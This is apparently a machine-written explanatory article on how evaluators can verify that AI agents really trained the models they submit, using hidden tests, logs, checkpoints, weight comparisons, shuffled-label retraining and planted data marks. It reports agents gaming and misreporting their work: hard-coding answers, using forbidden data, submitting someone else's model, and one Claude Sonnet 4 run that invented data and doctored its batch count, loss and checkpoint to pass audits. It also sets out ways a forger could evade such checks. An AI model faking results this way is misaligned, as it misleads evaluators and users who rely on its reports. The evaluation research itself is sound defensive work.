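But the hidden score alone isn't enough to detect the cheating. An accuracy of 81% on census data looks like ordinary work until it is compared with the public score of 100%. In a Russian text normalisation task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the public answers and scored 1.00 in public and 0.97 in private. When the prompt explicitly forbade this, it scored 0.97 on both. A user who looks only at hidden scores would judge the two programs equally good. A supporter of hidden testing would say this judgement is right, because the copied labels didn't affect the program's performance on new text.

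A large gap doesn't prove that an agent memorised anything either. Askarbekuly and colleagues ran their Quran experiment in two rounds. In the first, the agents could study the recordings that determined their score, and the failure report printed the correct verses. Codex's average error was about a tenth of Claude Code's, 0.007 against 0.078. But Codex's three final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One of Codex's programs also had a table entry that matched a single garbled transcript to its answer.

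For the second round, the team held out 107 recordings, removed the correct answers from the failure report, told the agents about the hidden data and isolated the runs from each other. Codex's programs no longer contained the verse numbers. The team made all four changes at once, so it is unclear which one was responsible, although memorised answers are of little use on recordings the agents haven't seen.

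After the first round, the team expected that Codex's solution would not transfer to new data. They were right that its score would drop more than Claude Code's between the training recordings and the held-out ones. In one run the error rose from 0.0075 to 0.087, more than tenfold, with no memorised verse numbers in the code. But Codex still did better than Claude Code at finding and splitting verses on the held-out recordings, and its three runs were more consistent. Its extra tuning had been mostly wasted effort, and it had done no harm. An evaluator who had rejected Codex's work because of its first-round behaviour, or because of the size of the gap, would have thrown away the better programs. (These were new programs, written under the new rules, so the result doesn't show that a program full of memorised answers would also have transferred.)

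### What passes a hidden test without the training

An agent can pass any hidden test without training a model, by submitting one that someone else has trained. PostTrainBench forbade submitting such models, but a ranking by hidden test scores alone would have put them first.

A high score on hidden data also doesn't show that an agent avoided forbidden data. In the main part of the flight experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules about data, including the seven with the highest hidden scores. Five of the ten had added the labelled 2006 file to their training data, although the rules reserved it for checking progress. They scored between 0.786 and 0.829, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.770. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that these models may be better, since they learned from more data, and from the right year. No agent saw the hidden flights and the test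 worked as intended, but an evaluator who chose the highest score would have picked a run that broke the rules.

The other five runs computed some of their inputs from the whole batch of flights they were scoring, so the prediction for one flight depended on which other flights were in the batch. That can help on a test that presents a million flights together, but a user who asks about one flight at a time may get worse predictions.

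A good heuristic can also pass a test on unseen data. The Quran programs, for example, clean up the spelling, look for short matching phrases and then align the transcript with the text of the Quran. The agents wrote these algorithms and adjusted them by trial and error, but the programs are not trained models in the sense of a neural network with fitted weights. The held-out score was a good reason to put one of them into the app, but it would not have been evidence that Codex had trained a model.

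A tougher test might separate hand-written rules from trained models, if hand-written rules break when conditions change and trained models adapt. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether hand-written rules break. The researchers had agents write programs that play Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row), Texas Hold'em, bridge and chess. In the main contest, most of the programs were conventional game code. Several used minimax, which searches ahead assuming the opponent will always make the best reply, together with hand-written rules for judging a position. The researchers then changed the rules of the games so that standard strategies would stop working, for instance by inverting the ranking of poker hands.

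Some programs did better under the altered rules and others did worse. The table shows how often each program beat the language model that wrote it, when that model chose moves directly.

| Language model that wrote the program | Gomoku, standard rules | Gomoku, altered rules | Bridge, standard rules | Bridge, altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
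| GPT-5 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If an evaluator had used bridge with altered rules as a test for training, Claude's program would have passed and GPT-5's would have failed, although both were hand-written strategies. The evidence is limited because each Gomoku figure comes from only a few games and the opponent also had to cope with the altered rules. The agents also wrote new programs for the altered games, so the results reflect an agent's ability to code for unfamiliar rules more than a fixed program's ability to handle a change. Still, an agent that is free to rewrite its program's rules can evidently do well in new conditions without training anything.

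How much this matters depends on what the user asked for. Someone who needs correct outputs for a stable task can reasonably accept a borrowed model or a good heuristic, if the licence allows it. But someone who plans to retrain the model every month needs a working training procedure, which neither provides. A benchmark meant to measure how well agents train models gives a wrong result if it counts either as a success.

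Fu and colleagues faced this problem in a separate machine-learning track, where agents had to generate games by self-play (a program playing against itself) and train a model on them. Most agents built only basic models with limited training. The differences between their scores were smaller than in the main contest, and the rankings changed. DeepSeek's agent had scored 0.23 in the main Gomoku contest with a program that made random or nearly random moves. In the machine-learning track it scored 0.61, close behind GPT-5's 0.63. Because each score is a win rate against the other entrants, it doesn't show whether the agent's training had worked or its opponents' barely trained models were easy to beat. The track's instructions therefore prohibited "pseudo-ML", listed random weights, unused optimizers and missing training loops as grounds for rejection, and required each agent to submit a file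 of trained weights.

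## The view that code, logs and checkpoints should show the training

Besides the file of weights that Fu and colleagues required, a real training run produces code, a log of losses, a series of checkpoints and some hours of activity on a graphics processor. On this view, an agent that claims to have trained a model should hand over these records, and the evaluator should check whether they agree with the claim and with each other. Unlike a hidden test, the records can often reveal that the agent borrowed a model or used a heuristic that happens to predict well.

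Records also reveal faults that a finished report leaves out. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had a language model audit papers from two automated research systems for faults such as choosing which experiment to report by its test score. The auditor was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Both systems sometimes invented their own datasets or used only part of the supplied data without saying so in the paper.

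### Complete training code that may never have run

Most reviewers start with the code. They can look for the command that updates the weights and check whether the program runs it, since it may be in a function that nothing calls or behind a setting that is switched off. They should also check that the program making the final predictions loads the checkpoint that the training loop saved.

But training code doesn't prove that anyone ran it. Agents4Science's *Detailed Code Audit Report* examines a submission to a Stanford conference for research by AI agents. The submission uses a deep Q-network, a small neural network that learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward, to choose investments in office buildings. The audit found a full training loop that computes a loss, updates the weights and saves the model. The learning rate and batch size matched the paper, and the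 code contained no hard-coded results. This would have satisfied a reviewer who only wanted to see a working update command.

The folder, however, contained no saved model and no record of any decisions the network had made, and the file of running times was empty. The reason was in a note among the results, which read "training not executed in this environment". PyTorch was not installed. The training would take between seconds and minutes on an ordinary processor, by the audit's estimate, so computing time was not the obstacle.

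The evaluation code contains another clue. To pick an action, it multiplies the description of the building by the weights of the network's last layer and skips the two layers before it. The audit treats this as a bug that produces wrong results. By the audit's own figures, though, the line could not have produced any results, because the last layer expects 64 numbers and the description has 14, so the program would stop with an error. Nobody can have run that line successfully. The audit still calls the core research "likely valid", which seems generous. The training may have happened elsewhere with other code, but nothing in the submission supports that. (The note did disclose the missing run, so this is a poor example of deception.)

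### Reading a training log

The first number in a loss log is easy to check. An untrained classifier choosing between k equally common answers should start with a loss near ln k, which is 0.693 for two answers and 2.303 for ten. A language model with random weights and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) starts near 11.9. A model already trained on a lot of text starts far lower. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports an average loss of 2.23 over a run that trained a small base model further on Wikipedia articles. If an agent claims to have fine-tuned such a model and its log starts at 11.9, the agent probably never loaded the base model's weights.

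The loss should also be noisy, because each step uses a different batch and some batches are harder than others. If the losses of single examples have a standard deviation of s, the average over a batch of B examples varies by about s/√B. With s = 0.8 and B = 64, the variation is about 0.1, so a loss that falls by exactly 0.01 at every step would be very hard to believe. Larger batches make the curve smoother, and so does logging running averages.

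Moukpe and colleagues print the log of a run that passed their audit. In this run, an agent trained a model to predict whether drugs are toxic. At every fifth epoch (a full pass through the training data), the training loss was 0.152, 0.043, 0.030, 0.024, 0.024 and 0.034. The score on separate validation data peaked at 0.995 at the first of these points, fell to 0.941, recovered to 0.971 and fell again, as the model began to memorise its training examples. An agent inventing a log to impress someone would probably have shown steadier improvement, but a more careful agent could have invented this pattern. Moukpe and colleagues warn that the pattern is not sufficient evidence on its own.

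Some logs also give the gradient norm, which is the overall size of the gradient, √(g₁² + g₂² + …). If it is zero throughout, the model learned nothing. It can also tie the log to the checkpoints, because in plain gradient descent each step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient norm:

‖wₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖ = learning rate × ‖gₜ‖

In the one-weight example, that is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. An agent that invents its log and its checkpoints separately will probably get this wrong. The equation doesn't hold in this simple form for Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks, because Adam rescales every gradient.

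If the agent used the Adam optimizer, the evaluator can check the optimizer's saved state, which holds two running averages for each parameter and a count of the steps taken. The step count should match the log. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the averages take up 13.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number, or about a quarter of that with compressed versions of Adam. Many people delete this file as soon as training ends, so its absence means little unless the evaluator asked for it beforehand.

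Successive checkpoints should differ, and the last one should be identical to the submitted model. An agent can easily forge the intermediate checkpoints by blending the first and last in equal steps. The difference between each checkpoint and the next is then exactly the same, which practically never happens when a model trains on random batches.

File timestamps should be in the right order and fall within the session, and GPU logs should show that the GPU was busy while the loss was falling. An agent that controls the machine can change a file's timestamp with one command, so these records are much stronger evidence if the evaluator's own system kept them.

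### Whether the run could have been that quick

Simple arithmetic can show that a log is false. Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4 per parameter.

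Suppose an agent reports that it trained all the weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, using one H100 processor.

1. The training needs 6 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 1.02 × 10¹⁸ operations.
2. An efficient run on an H100 might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. The run should therefore take about 2,550 seconds, or 43 minutes.

If the log records three minutes, the processor would have needed to perform 5.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is more than five times the H100's theoretical maximum of about 10¹⁵ at the usual precision, so the log must be wrong about the time, the number of tokens or the model.

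An agent might answer that it used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices. LoRA skips part of the gradient computation and lowers the total to roughly 4 × N × D, but the run would still take 28 minutes.

The check can only catch runs that are too fast, because honest runs are often much slower than the minimum. One of Altaf's fine-tunes of a model with half a billion parameters used about 5 million tokens. By the formula, an H100 could do that in 40 seconds, but it took 2.8 hours on a small graphics card. A forger who knows the formula can also make a script wait for 43 minutes. And the check is useless for small models, which may really train in seconds.

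### How far the weights should move

If the evaluator has the starting weights W₀ and the final weights W₁, the relative weight change is

‖W₁ − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖,

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squares. If a model's two weights go from (3, 4) to (3.03, 4.04), the change has a length of 0.05 and the original weights a length of 5, so the relative change is 1%. (In the one-weight example the starting weight was 0, so the ratio has no value and the evaluator must look at the plain difference.)

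A change of exactly zero usually means the agent returned the base model. Real training runs differ too much to set a minimum above zero. Altaf compared published models with the versions they started from. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) measured two models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward.

| Training | Relative weight change | Measured by |
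|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematics specialists, trained further on a lot of data | About 100% | Altaf |
| Seven general models trained to follow instructions | 1–13% | Altaf |
| OLMo 2 1B, training on human preferences | Under 0.5% | Altaf |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | Under 0.5% | Altaf |
| 14-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on all weights | About 0.1% | Verma |
| 32-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning with LoRA | About 0.015% | Verma |

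The size of the change also depends on the kind of training, even with the same base model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured a similar ratio on two base models and found values of about 0.0014 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.0035 and 0.0094 after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. A rule that required a change of at least 1% would reject many models that were really trained.

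Counting how many weights changed is no better. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed 4–31.5% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85–94%. But in *TopoTuner* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics changed only 15–31%, and in *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), about 98% changed in every version of a model, including the one trained by reinforcement learning.

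Much of this disagreement probably comes from rounding and from how small a change each team counted. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only about two or three decimal digits. The next number above 1 in this format is roughly 1.008, so if the optimizer adds 0.001 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1, even if this step is repeated a thousand times. Altaf lost a first round of experiments this way, with 77–98% of the weights never changing although the training had run. An evaluator who finds many unchanged weights should therefore ask about the number format before concluding that the model wasn't trained.

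A large change in the weights also doesn't show that the model learned anything useful. Altaf trained a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, then repeated the training after swapping the labels in a random half of the pairs. Both runs changed the weights by the same amount. On new pairs, the properly trained model preferred the better answer 65% of the time and the other model 51%. Training on text with the words in random order changed the weights slightly more than training on real instructions. Comparing weights would not detect either kind of degenerate training.

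The comparison can catch an agent that fakes a change by adding random noise to the base model. In one of Altaf's real fine-tunes, the strongest single direction of change in each weight matrix accounted for an average of 4.2% of the total squared change, compared with 0.6% for pure noise. Noise also damages the model. When Altaf added noise to a base model, matching the size of the change real training would have made, the model's score on school mathematics fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%.

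### Recognising somebody else's model

The evaluator also has to compare the submission with models other than the assigned base to detect model substitution. Kimi K2.5, for example, submitted a finished Qwen model. Subtracting that model's published weights from the submission would have given zero, which would have exposed the substitution even if the agent had not admitted it.

An agent could disguise a copy of the finished model by training it a little further. Detecting this requires measuring the submission's distance from both the assigned base and the finished model. Suppose that the finished model is 5% away from the base and that the agent's own training moves the weights by 1% in an unrelated direction. An honest submission is then 1% from the base and about √(5² + 1²) = 5.1% from the finished model, while a disguised copy is about 5.1% from the base and 1% from the finished model.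 Checking only whether the submission descends from the base would not catch the copy, because the finished model also descends from the base.

The evaluator also needs the right base model. Altaf found that the published OLMo 2 1B model, after supervised fine-tuning, had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the default download of its supposed base. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The actual base was a less prominent version on the same download page, which had a similarity of 0.995. An evaluator who used the default file could have accused an honest team of substitution.

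If an agent really trained a model from scratch, the model's weights should be unrelated to those of any public model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test this using the order of a network's hidden units, the small computing elements inside each layer. The order is arbitrary, since someone could shuffle the units and rewire them without changing any output. Two models trained from separate random starts should therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, while a fine-tuned model normally keeps the order of the model it started from. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and measures how well their positions agree. It then gives an exact probability that a match this good would arise by chance.

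The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models. It still worked on a model that had trained on another 750 billion tokens. But an agent can defeat it by copying a model and then shuffling its units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first undoes the shuffling. This test works even if the agent also retrains whole layers, but unlike the first, it doesn't give exact probabilities.

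When two models' weights have different shapes, one set can't be subtracted from the other. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares such models by measuring the overall size of the weights in each layer and checking whether the sizes rise and fall in the same way from the first layer to the last. On more than 110 pairs of models, this distinguished unrelated models from those of the same series much better than older methods did.

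Sometimes the evaluator can only send questions to the model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the submission and a suspected parent the same T random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token:

agreement = (number of identical next tokens) / T

No fixed level of agreement proves descent, so Nikolić and colleagues compare the submission's agreement with the suspected parent to its agreement with unrelated control models. If the submission agrees with the suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 410, the gap is more than nine standard errors. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. The researchers did not test it against agents that deliberately disguise a model.

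All these methods require a list of models the agent might have copied, so they will miss a copy of a private model. Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent if it only learned to imitate another model's answers. In that case the agent did train a model, although the source of its data may still be a problem.

### DeltaML-Bench and its four layers of checks

Moukpe and colleagues built many of these ideas into DeltaML-Bench, which they published in August 2026. It has 48 tasks, chosen from about 380 candidates. Each task gives the agent a research paper, along with its code, data and published score, which the agent has to beat. People first checked that each project's training would start on a single graphics processor and finish in an estimated 24 hours or less.

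| Layer | What it examines | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Code rules | Fixed return values, numbers that match the reported score, words such as "dummy" or "fake", unfinished functions, and error handlers that return a ready-made score | Any violation gives a score of zero |
| Artifact checks | Checkpoint size, number of batches, fall in the loss, file times, and whether the log agrees with the reported score | Minimums of 1–50 megabytes, 10–200 batches and a fall of 0.01–0.1 |
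| AI judge (optional) | Whether the code contains real training or fabricates its results | Invalid if the judge is more than 70% confident of gaming |
| Forensic review | The full transcript, which another language model reads for evidence of weight updates and access to the data | Pass or fail |

A missing checkpoint invalidates a run, while a missing log only leads to a warning. The size threshold could be unfair to small models. One task is based on SparseTSF, a forecasting method that needs only about 1,000 parameters, which fit into 4 kilobytes. If even the lowest threshold applied to that task, an honest agent would have to pad its file to pass.

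The team tested Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 with two scaffolds. Modular is a general-purpose design adapted from earlier work. ARG is the team's own design, and it explores several solutions in parallel and analyses its failures. Each combination of model and scaffold had four six-hour attempts and two twelve-hour attempts at every task. With Modular, the audit flagged 33.3% of Claude's six-hour runs and 47.9% of its twelve-hour runs, compared with 10.9% and 9.4% for GPT-5. The audit flagged none of the 576 runs with ARG.

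Moukpe and colleagues did not explain this difference, which would have taken an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of the scaffold at a time. Claude failed to beat the published score in 80% of its twelve-hour ARG runs, so the explanation can't simply be that agents with ARG succeeded honestly and had no need to cheat. Those runs lasted only 0.8 hours on average, so perhaps ARG made it easier to stop. The reported timing of the cheating doesn't settle the question either. The team writes that gaming clusters after an agent has used 60% of its budget, which is 7.2 hours of a twelve-hour run. But Claude's twelve-hour Modular runs averaged 1.6 hours, so at most 22% of them can have lasted that long, and the audit flagged more than twice that share.

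The zero may also be too low, since the team did not measure how often the audit is wrong, and its results suggest that the audit missed at least one case. One task is to summarise news articles, scored by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary on a scale up to 100. The published score is 27.4. With Modular, GPT-5 beat it in one of four six-hour runs, and the average improvement over the four was 66.241%. Failed runs count as zero, so the successful run improved on the published score by 264.96%, which means it scored 100. No real summariser reproduces every reference word for word, so either the agent used the reference summaries or the evaluation was broken, yet the audit flagged none of these four runs. ARG's runs on the same task averaged between 65% and 110% above the published score, so they are also worth checking.

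### How one agent forged the records

In 23 of the 45 flagged runs that Moukpe and colleagues sorted by type, the agent replaced the real data with invented data. In 8, it manipulated the files that the checks examined. Claude Sonnet 4 with Modular did both in one run. The task was to predict a property of molecules in the ZINC dataset with a mean error below the published 0.065.

The agent first read the code and tried to train the required model, but the run timed out, software packages were missing and the data had the wrong shape. After about two hours it switched to a simpler model, which ran for half an hour without finishing. An even smaller version also ran for half an hour without finishing. Four and a half hours into the session, the agent found that PyTorch would not load, and said it would write a solution without PyTorch that "still meets the requirements".

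The new program filled its inputs with random numbers. It drew the answers at random too, from a bell curve centred on 0.065 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The agent had thus used the published error as if it were a property of molecules. The program then prepared the evidence:

- It raised the recorded number of batches to 55 if the real number was lower.
- If the loss had fallen by less than 0.05, it rewrote the last value to show a fall of 0.1.
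- It added about a million random numbers to the checkpoint, which made the file 4 megabytes larger.

The agent reported an error of 0.0264, an improvement of 59%, along with 640 batches and an 8.7-megabyte checkpoint. This was a poor result even on the agent's own invented data, where a program that always answered 0.065 would have had an average error of about 0.016. The line that enlarges the checkpoint uses PyTorch, which suggests that the library was loading again by then, but the agent did not go back to the real task.

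The artifact checks look for exactly the three quantities that the program adjusted, and a comment in the code about meeting requirements suggests that the agent knew this. The forensic review covered the whole transcript and failed the run. Running the model on real molecules would also have exposed the problem, but the benchmark gets its score by calling an evaluation function that the agent wrote.

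Code, logs and checkpoints are more useful for refuting a claim of training than for confirming it. Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of agents that train a model leave complete records, and that 60% of agents that fake it write convincing ones. An evaluator who starts at even odds and finds complete records should put the probability of real training at 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.60), or 62%. If the records are missing, the probability drops to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.40), or about 5%.

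Both assumptions depend on what the evaluator does. Honest agents will leave complete records only if someone tells them beforehand what to keep. Otherwise records may be missing even though the training was real, as with the two detector models whose training Ma and colleagues confirmed from recovered files. The 60% figure applies when the agent can write the records itself. If the evaluator's own system keeps them, and only 2% of fakes get through, complete records raise the probability of real training to 98%.

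## The view that the model should be tested by changing its weights and its data

An evaluator can also test the submission by changing the model's weights or its training data. If training produced the model's behaviour, changing the weights must change the outputs, and changing the training data must change the weights. The test doesn't rely on the agent's account of its work, so a forged log or a misleading report doesn't affect the result.

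### Putting back the starting weights

The easiest test is to replace the delivered weights with the ones the model had before training, change nothing else, and score the program again. In the one-weight example, this means resetting w from 0.05 to 0. A program that uses its weight will then output 0.5 for every input, while one that never opens the checkpoint will produce the same outputs as before. If the score doesn't change, the program either ignores the model or gains nothing measurable from it.

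*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used this kind of test for another purpose, to check pictures meant to show which parts of an image led a network to its answer. The researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and drew the maps again. The maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, stayed the same, so they can't have depended on anything the network had learned. These maps had looked convincing, as did the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

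Resetting one layer at a time is useful with agents' submissions too. Gwardys describes a bug in which the optimizer never updates a new last layer. Resetting the whole model would still lower the score, but resetting only that layer would change nothing.

The replacement weights should match the agent's claim. The evaluator should use fresh random weights if the agent says it trained a network from scratch, and the base model's weights if it says it fine-tuned a base model. Random weights would ruin any language model, so using them would not test the fine-tuning.

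Resetting a model's weights at random may not reduce its score to chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for recognisable features inside three language models, scored so that 0.5 is chance. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, but the same models with random weights scored between 0.60 and 0.68, because some of the similarity between input words survives random processing. It is therefore better to compare the submitted model with several randomly reset copies than with a theoretical 50%.

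A large fall in performance after a weight reset shows that the program uses its weights, but they may not come from the agent's training. A borrowed model would fall just as far, and so would a network whose weights an agent had written directly. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the rules of Go on a 9×9 board and asked it to write the weights of a network, with no training and no chance to run the network first. The result had 1.48 million parameters and won 85–94% of 128 games against each of three trained opponents, though the opponents were weak. Claude also wrote networks for simpler control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and on four of five tasks they beat networks trained for 100,000 steps. According to Kundu, each of these control networks carries out a textbook method. They are essentially heuristics stored as weights, and a weight reset can't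 distinguish them from trained models.

An agent could also fake the drop in performance by adding a line of code that corrupts the output whenever the checkpoint's hash changes. The evaluator should therefore read the code that loads the weights before trusting the result.

### Removing the rules around the model

Next, the evaluator can keep the weights and remove the hand-written parts, such as keyword rules, tables of stored answers and corrections to the output. A fallback should raise an exception instead of returning a value, and the evaluator should count the exceptions. Then the line in DeltaML-Bench that returned the published error of 0.065 would have stopped the program instead of giving it a plausible score.

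If the model is responsible for most of the score, the score should fall only a little without the rules. If it falls to the level of an untrained model, the rules were responsible for the result.

Each part's contribution is hard to guess without testing it. In another of Kundu's experiments, Claude edited the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 6.7% to between 51% and 58%. One part of the edit made the model's choice of words more random, and the other changed how readily it wrote "Wait" or stopped reasoning. Kundu tested the first part alone, and the model scored 21–22%, so that part produced about a third of the gain. On a test of following instructions, the same part accounted for nearly all of the gain.

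Removing code can also break a program that really uses a trained model. A chess program needs code to reject illegal moves, however well its network is trained. The evaluator should leave such code in place and replace any rule that chooses between options with a random choice.

A more serious difficulty is that when a rule and a model are both good, removing either one barely changes the score, because the other still works. The evaluator may then conclude that neither matters. The solution is to test them in combination.

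### Retraining on shuffled labels

To test whether the training data matter, the evaluator shuffles the labels among the training examples. Each label is as common as before, but it no longer has anything to do with its input. The evaluator then runs the agent's training script on the shuffled data and scores the new model on unseen examples with their correct labels. The model should do no better than chance if the script learns from labels, but its score will not drop if the script hides a hand-written rule or an existing model.

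Statisticians call this a permutation test. In *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, Ojala and Garriga (2010) studied it as a way to test whether a classifier has found a real pattern, and noted that computational biologists already used it widely. They also studied a version that shuffles each input feature among examples of the same class. If the score falls, the classifier was relying on combinations of features.

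The evaluator can turn the result into a p-value, the probability of a score this good if the labels made no difference:

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs at least as good as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

The 1s are there because the real run counts as one of the possible arrangements. If the evaluator makes 99 shuffled runs and none is as good as the real one, p is 1/100, or 0.01. For a hand-written rule that ignores the training data, every shuffled run ties with the real one and p is 100/100, or 1.

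A score can look better than chance and still fail this test. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a classifier that used brain recordings to separate two kinds of dementia scored 0.670, while the shuffled runs averaged 0.517. But the shuffled scores varied a lot, and p was 0.099, which is what 100 shuffled runs would give if nine of them scored at least as high as the real one.

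Very small datasets also limit the test, because p can't be smaller than 1/M, where M is the number of distinct ways to arrange the labels (*Beyond Perfect Scores*, 2026). With six patients, three of them ill, there are only 20 arrangements, so p is at least 0.05.

The evaluator has to use unseen examples, because a network can memorise shuffled labels, and a log of its falling training losses would not reveal this. Adebayo and colleagues trained image networks on shuffled labels until the networks got more than 95% of the training examples right, but they did no better than guessing on test images.

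Computing time is the main obstacle. Repeating a ten-hour run 99 times takes 990 hours, or about six weeks on one machine. Three runs with shuffled labels can't bring the p-value below 0.25, but if the score falls from 80% to about 50% in all three, the labels very probably mattered.

Shuffling only the test labels and leaving the model as it is saves time, but a good heuristic passes this test easily. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that this version tests whether the finished classifier beats chance, while retraining tests whether there is anything to learn from the data.

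Models that start with a lot of knowledge can give confusing results. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. An evaluator who expected random rewards to produce no improvement would have wrongly suspected that the training was fake.

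One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards produced only small, unstable gains on newly made calculation problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) instead proposes that random rewards sometimes reinforce useful behaviour the model already shows. The question is still open, but under either explanation, the evaluator of a fine-tuned model should use fresh test questions and compare the shuffled runs with the base model's score instead of with chance.

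A convincing drop in score doesn't rule out leaked test data either, according to the guidance for *bioLeak* (2026), a software tool for finding leakage. If a model scored well because its training data contained test answers, shuffling those answers will also lower its score.

### The first three tests on a game-playing program

Suppose an agent receives 20,000 recorded games of Connect Four and has to train a network that predicts the winner from the board position. The agent submits a program with a small network and a rule-based move chooser. The rules check for winning moves, blocks and traps, and the network rates the remaining moves. The program wins 78% of 400 games against a fixed opponent, give or take 4 points. A player that makes random legal moves wins 30%.

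The evaluator tries each change with the rules in place and, where it makes sense, without them. When removing the rules, the evaluator keeps the code that rejects illegal moves. For the shuffled runs, the evaluator swaps winners between whole games, because all positions from one game share a result. The table gives three sets of invented results the evaluator might see.

| Version of the program | Rules do all the work | Network does much of it | Either can play alone |
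|---|---|---|---|
| As delivered | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Network reset to its starting weights | 77% | 52% | 77% |
| Rules removed | 31% | 66% | 66% |
| Network retrained on shuffled winners, rules kept | 77% | 52% | 77% |
| Network retrained on shuffled winners, rules removed | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the first case, the reset makes no real difference, since 77% is well within the margin of error, and the network alone plays like a random player. If 8 of 19 shuffled runs win at least 78% of their games, p is 9/20, or 0.45. The agent may have run a training loop, but the training contributed nothing to the score.

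In the second case, the network clearly matters. The reset lowers the score by 26 points, and the network beats the random player by 36 points without help from the rules. None of the 19 shuffled runs reaches 78%, so p is 1/20, or 0.05.

The third case is the most likely to lead to a false accusation. The agent trained a good network, then added rules that made it unnecessary. While the rules are in place, neither resetting the network nor retraining it on shuffled winners shows that its training matters. Without the rules, the trained network wins 66% of games, and the networks trained on shuffled winners win 30%. A user who wants to know how well the network itself plays needs the 66% figure, not the 78%.

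A dishonest agent could still produce the middle column by submitting someone else's network along with a working script that trains a weaker one. The borrowed network's performance would drop after the reset, and the script would fail on shuffled winners, as an honest script would. To detect this, the evaluator would have to run the script on the real winners and find that the resulting network falls short of 78%.

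### Planting a pattern in the training data

If the evaluator supplies the data, they can hide a harmless pattern in it and look for traces of it in the finished model. Their absence can reveal a borrowed model even if the evaluator doesn't know where it came from, which comparing weights with those of known models can't do.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, developed a method for images. A typical image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features, and then gives each class a score by weighting those features. The method has three steps:

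1. For each class, choose a random direction u in the space of features.
2. Change the pixels of some of that class's pictures very slightly, so that their features move in the direction u.
3. After training, measure the cosine similarity between u and the classifier's weights for that class.

If the model never saw the marked pictures, this similarity averages 0 and has a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of features. With 512 features, the standard deviation is 1/√512 = 0.044, so a similarity of 0.2 would be about 4.5 standard deviations above average. Combining the results for all classes gives a single p-value.

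The test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴ for a network trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, when only 1% of the pictures carried the mark. The marks hardly changed the network's accuracy. For two networks that had never seen the marks, the p-values were 0.15 and 0.51, as expected. The evidence at 1% was weaker for VGG-16, another type of network, where the p-value was about 0.007. Sablayrolles and colleagues also tried the test with access only to a model's outputs. Comparing the model's loss on marked and unmarked pictures revealed the mark only when about 20% of the training pictures carried it. Training a second network to imitate the model's outputs, then examining that network's weights, revealed the mark at 2%.

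Later work extended the idea to text. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes fine-tuning a language model on instructions that another model had written with a statistical watermark, which is a slight preference for certain words. The watermark left a detectable trace in the fine-tuned model.

A simpler version would suit an ordinary text classifier. The evaluator invents five nonsense words, gives each one a label drawn at random from ten, and adds a few examples of each to the training data. A model not trained on these examples would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching all five labels. The evaluator should also try nonsense words that were not in the data. When Sablayrolles and colleagues tested a similar trigger on images, they found that any random noise produced the same reaction, so the reaction didn't prove that the network had been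 trained on their particular mark.

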